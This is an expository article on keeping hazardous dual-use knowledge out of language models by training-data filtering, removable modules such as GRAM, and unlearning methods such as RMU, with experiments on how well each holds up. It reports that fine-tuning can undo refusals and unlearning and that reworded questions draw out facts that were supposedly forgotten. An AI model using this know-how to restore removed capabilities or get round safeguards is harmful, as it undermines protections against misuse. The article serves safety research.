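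Their main test used a model with 800 million parameters and four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which was a stand-in for specialized code. Each topic made up about 0.25% of the training text. Removing a module worked about as well as training a separate model without the topic, and required one training run instead of five. The removal was also about as hard to reverse by fine-tuning on half a million tokens from the removed topic. When the topics were instead removed with an unlearning method after training, fine-tuning mostly restored them.

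In the most informative experiment on incomplete lists, the researchers labelled only half of the training data. After filtering, the model scored 0.85 on the topics that filtering was supposed to remove, meaning that it predicted text on those topics as well as the ordinary model did 85% of the way through training. So deleting half of the documents on a topic had only a modest effect.

GRAM scored 0.60 in the same test. Roland and colleagues think that once the labelled papers have made a module specialize in virology, most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers goes into that module too, so the developer doesn't need to find every paper. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports the same tendency.

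Neither score measures the share of knowledge that survives. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English, which it can learn from other text. In an earlier test with children's stories, filtering out every story on one topic still left a score of 0.65. The missing labels may also have been easier to handle than real labelling errors. Roland and colleagues list errors that depend on the content as an open problem, and a filter that misses one language or one kind of source would make such errors.

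The researchers tested models with up to five billion parameters and found that removal became more effective as models grew, relative to ordinary models of the same size. But the larger models were still better at the removed topics than the smaller ones. This absolute level of ability matters more if a developer cares whether a model can give dangerous help at all.

### What developers report

Some developers now say they filter hazardous material out of the training data for released models. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weights model that it filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Rathi and Radford, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, write that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety.

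Outsiders can't judge the results from these statements. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such reports in 2025 and found that none explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked that the filter worked. "We filtered the data" could mean blocking a few websites or using a classifier that removes a tenth of the corpus.

Removable modules are further from use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work on GRAM, says the company has not applied the method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

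### Removing a topic after training

To remove knowledge of a topic from a finished model, a developer has to work from a sample of documents. WMDP made this a standard exercise in which an unlearning method is given documents on the topic and questions test whether the model still has the knowledge. Like the ten pages about Paris, the sample doesn't define how much the topic covers. It could represent a few techniques, all of virology or most of biology.

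*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) studies a related problem, in which a developer has found only some of the data that is harming a model. Most methods failed unless the developer had identified most of the bad data. Even retraining from scratch without the known part failed, because the model learned from the part that nobody had found. So a developer trying to remove a topic from a model can fail even after perfectly removing every listed document.

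Allouah and colleagues (2026) ask instead which documents to remove when a developer wants to shift the data away from an entire domain. If some documents are much more typical of the domain than others, removing the most typical ones first shifts the data further than removing the same number at random. Triantafillou and colleagues give toxic language and biases as examples of targets for this work. The approach suits these tendencies better than hazardous facts, because a corpus with far fewer toxic comments produces a less toxic model, but a few untypical documents left in the corpus may be enough to convey a hazardous fact.

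The examples that a method should leave alone matter as much as the ones it should remove. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* states as a general rule that these examples, called the retain set, determine what the model actually forgets. To test this, the researchers made a three-billion-parameter model forget 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster, using two sets of training examples. The narrow set had only direct questions about the disaster and questions about related subjects that the model should still answer. The broader set added reversed questions, which give the fact and ask for the event, and harmless questions that resembled the forbidden ones in form or vocabulary.

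The table shows how many of the facts each model still revealed. In the last two columns, a fact counts as known if the model stated it in response to any version of the question, including indirect versions that don't name the disaster.

| Method | Direct questions, narrow training | Any question, narrow training | Any question, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% | 100% |
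| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 36% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who had asked the model treated with RMU only direct questions would have concluded that it had forgotten almost everything. The WMDP paper proposed RMU for removing hazardous knowledge. The test is strict, since each fact has up to 45 versions of the question and a single lucky guess counts against the method. This is arguably too strict for a disaster that everyone may read about, but it is roughly right for hazardous information, because someone who wants it badly enough will try more than one wording.

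Training on the narrow examples also damaged the models' knowledge outside the topic. Most of the models could no longer answer a question about the letters in the word "Challenger", because that word had appeared only in the text they were supposed to forget. All of them lost most or all of their knowledge of other facts about the shuttle. If the word "pathogen" appeared only in a forget set about weapons, a model might get worse at explaining why people should wash their hands. Someone has to decide which questions about pathogens are hazardous and which are about ordinary hygiene, then write enough examples of both.

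### Facts that no document states

Removing every document that states a fact may not prevent a model from learning it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it. No training example had identified the city, so a filter that looked for documents naming it would have found nothing to remove.

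Small fragments can add up in a similar way. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English pages, which is one reason they filter tokens rather than whole documents. They also warn, citing Treutlein and colleagues, that a model may learn something about the unwanted tokens if it can still read them as context, even when it isn't trained to predict them.

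It is uncertain how far this extends to dangerous knowledge. A few distances determine a city's position exactly, but a difficult laboratory procedure involves many details that don't follow from one another. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still knew plenty of general biology but scored at chance on the harder version of the test, so they evidently did not reconstruct much. However, those models were small and answered without reasoning first. A larger model that can reason at length might fill gaps that they could not, and none of these experiments tested that.

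### Dangerous details and ordinary science

The best argument for removing a topic from the training data is that a model can't output information it never learned, while other safeguards leave the knowledge in the model. A developer can train a model to refuse, or can check its answers with a second system, but people keep finding prompts that get around such measures. After releasing a model's parameters, the developer can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning may undo the refusals.

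Dual-use knowledge and ordinary science are learned from many of the same documents. The virology that explains how to weaken a virus for a vaccine overlaps with the virology someone would need to do harm. Roland and colleagues concede that where a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly. A narrow filter leaves the shared documents in the corpus, and a broad one takes useful knowledge away from doctors and researchers, who greatly outnumber people with bad intentions.

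Each side is right about a different kind of knowledge. A rare technical detail, such as an unusual step in a procedure, may depend on a few specialist papers. These papers probably share a distinctive vocabulary that a filter can recognize, and most users lose nothing when they are deleted. If ten documents state the detail, the filter in the illustration has a 90% chance of catching them all. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data.

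General competence is at the other extreme. Being able to plan an experiment, work out why it failed and understand a paper all help with dangerous work, and practically every scientific document helps teach these skills. As with counting, there is no natural set of documents that a developer could leave out to keep a model from learning them. Removing enough text to prevent this would make the model useless for science.

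The value of removing a topic from the training data therefore depends on who the developer is worried about and what that person lacks. An untrained person lacks both the details and the competence. A model without the details could still teach them biology well, and a web search might turn up the missing papers. A competent biologist may need only the rare details from a model, but is also better able to find them elsewhere. Filtering helps most when the details are hard to find by other means.

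Filtering works less well for attitudes than for facts. Models trained on data with the toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, possibly because a model needs to have seen some abuse to recognize and refuse it. Refusing medical questions does not seem to require such exposure, since Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to do it better than an unfiltered model did.

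A filtered model can still use text it is given, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect it to a database of sensitive papers that only trusted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need, could use. The company would then control access to a definite list of documents, which is easier than controlling knowledge spread through a model's parameters. This works only while the company runs the model itself, since anyone who downloads an open model can give it whatever papers they have.
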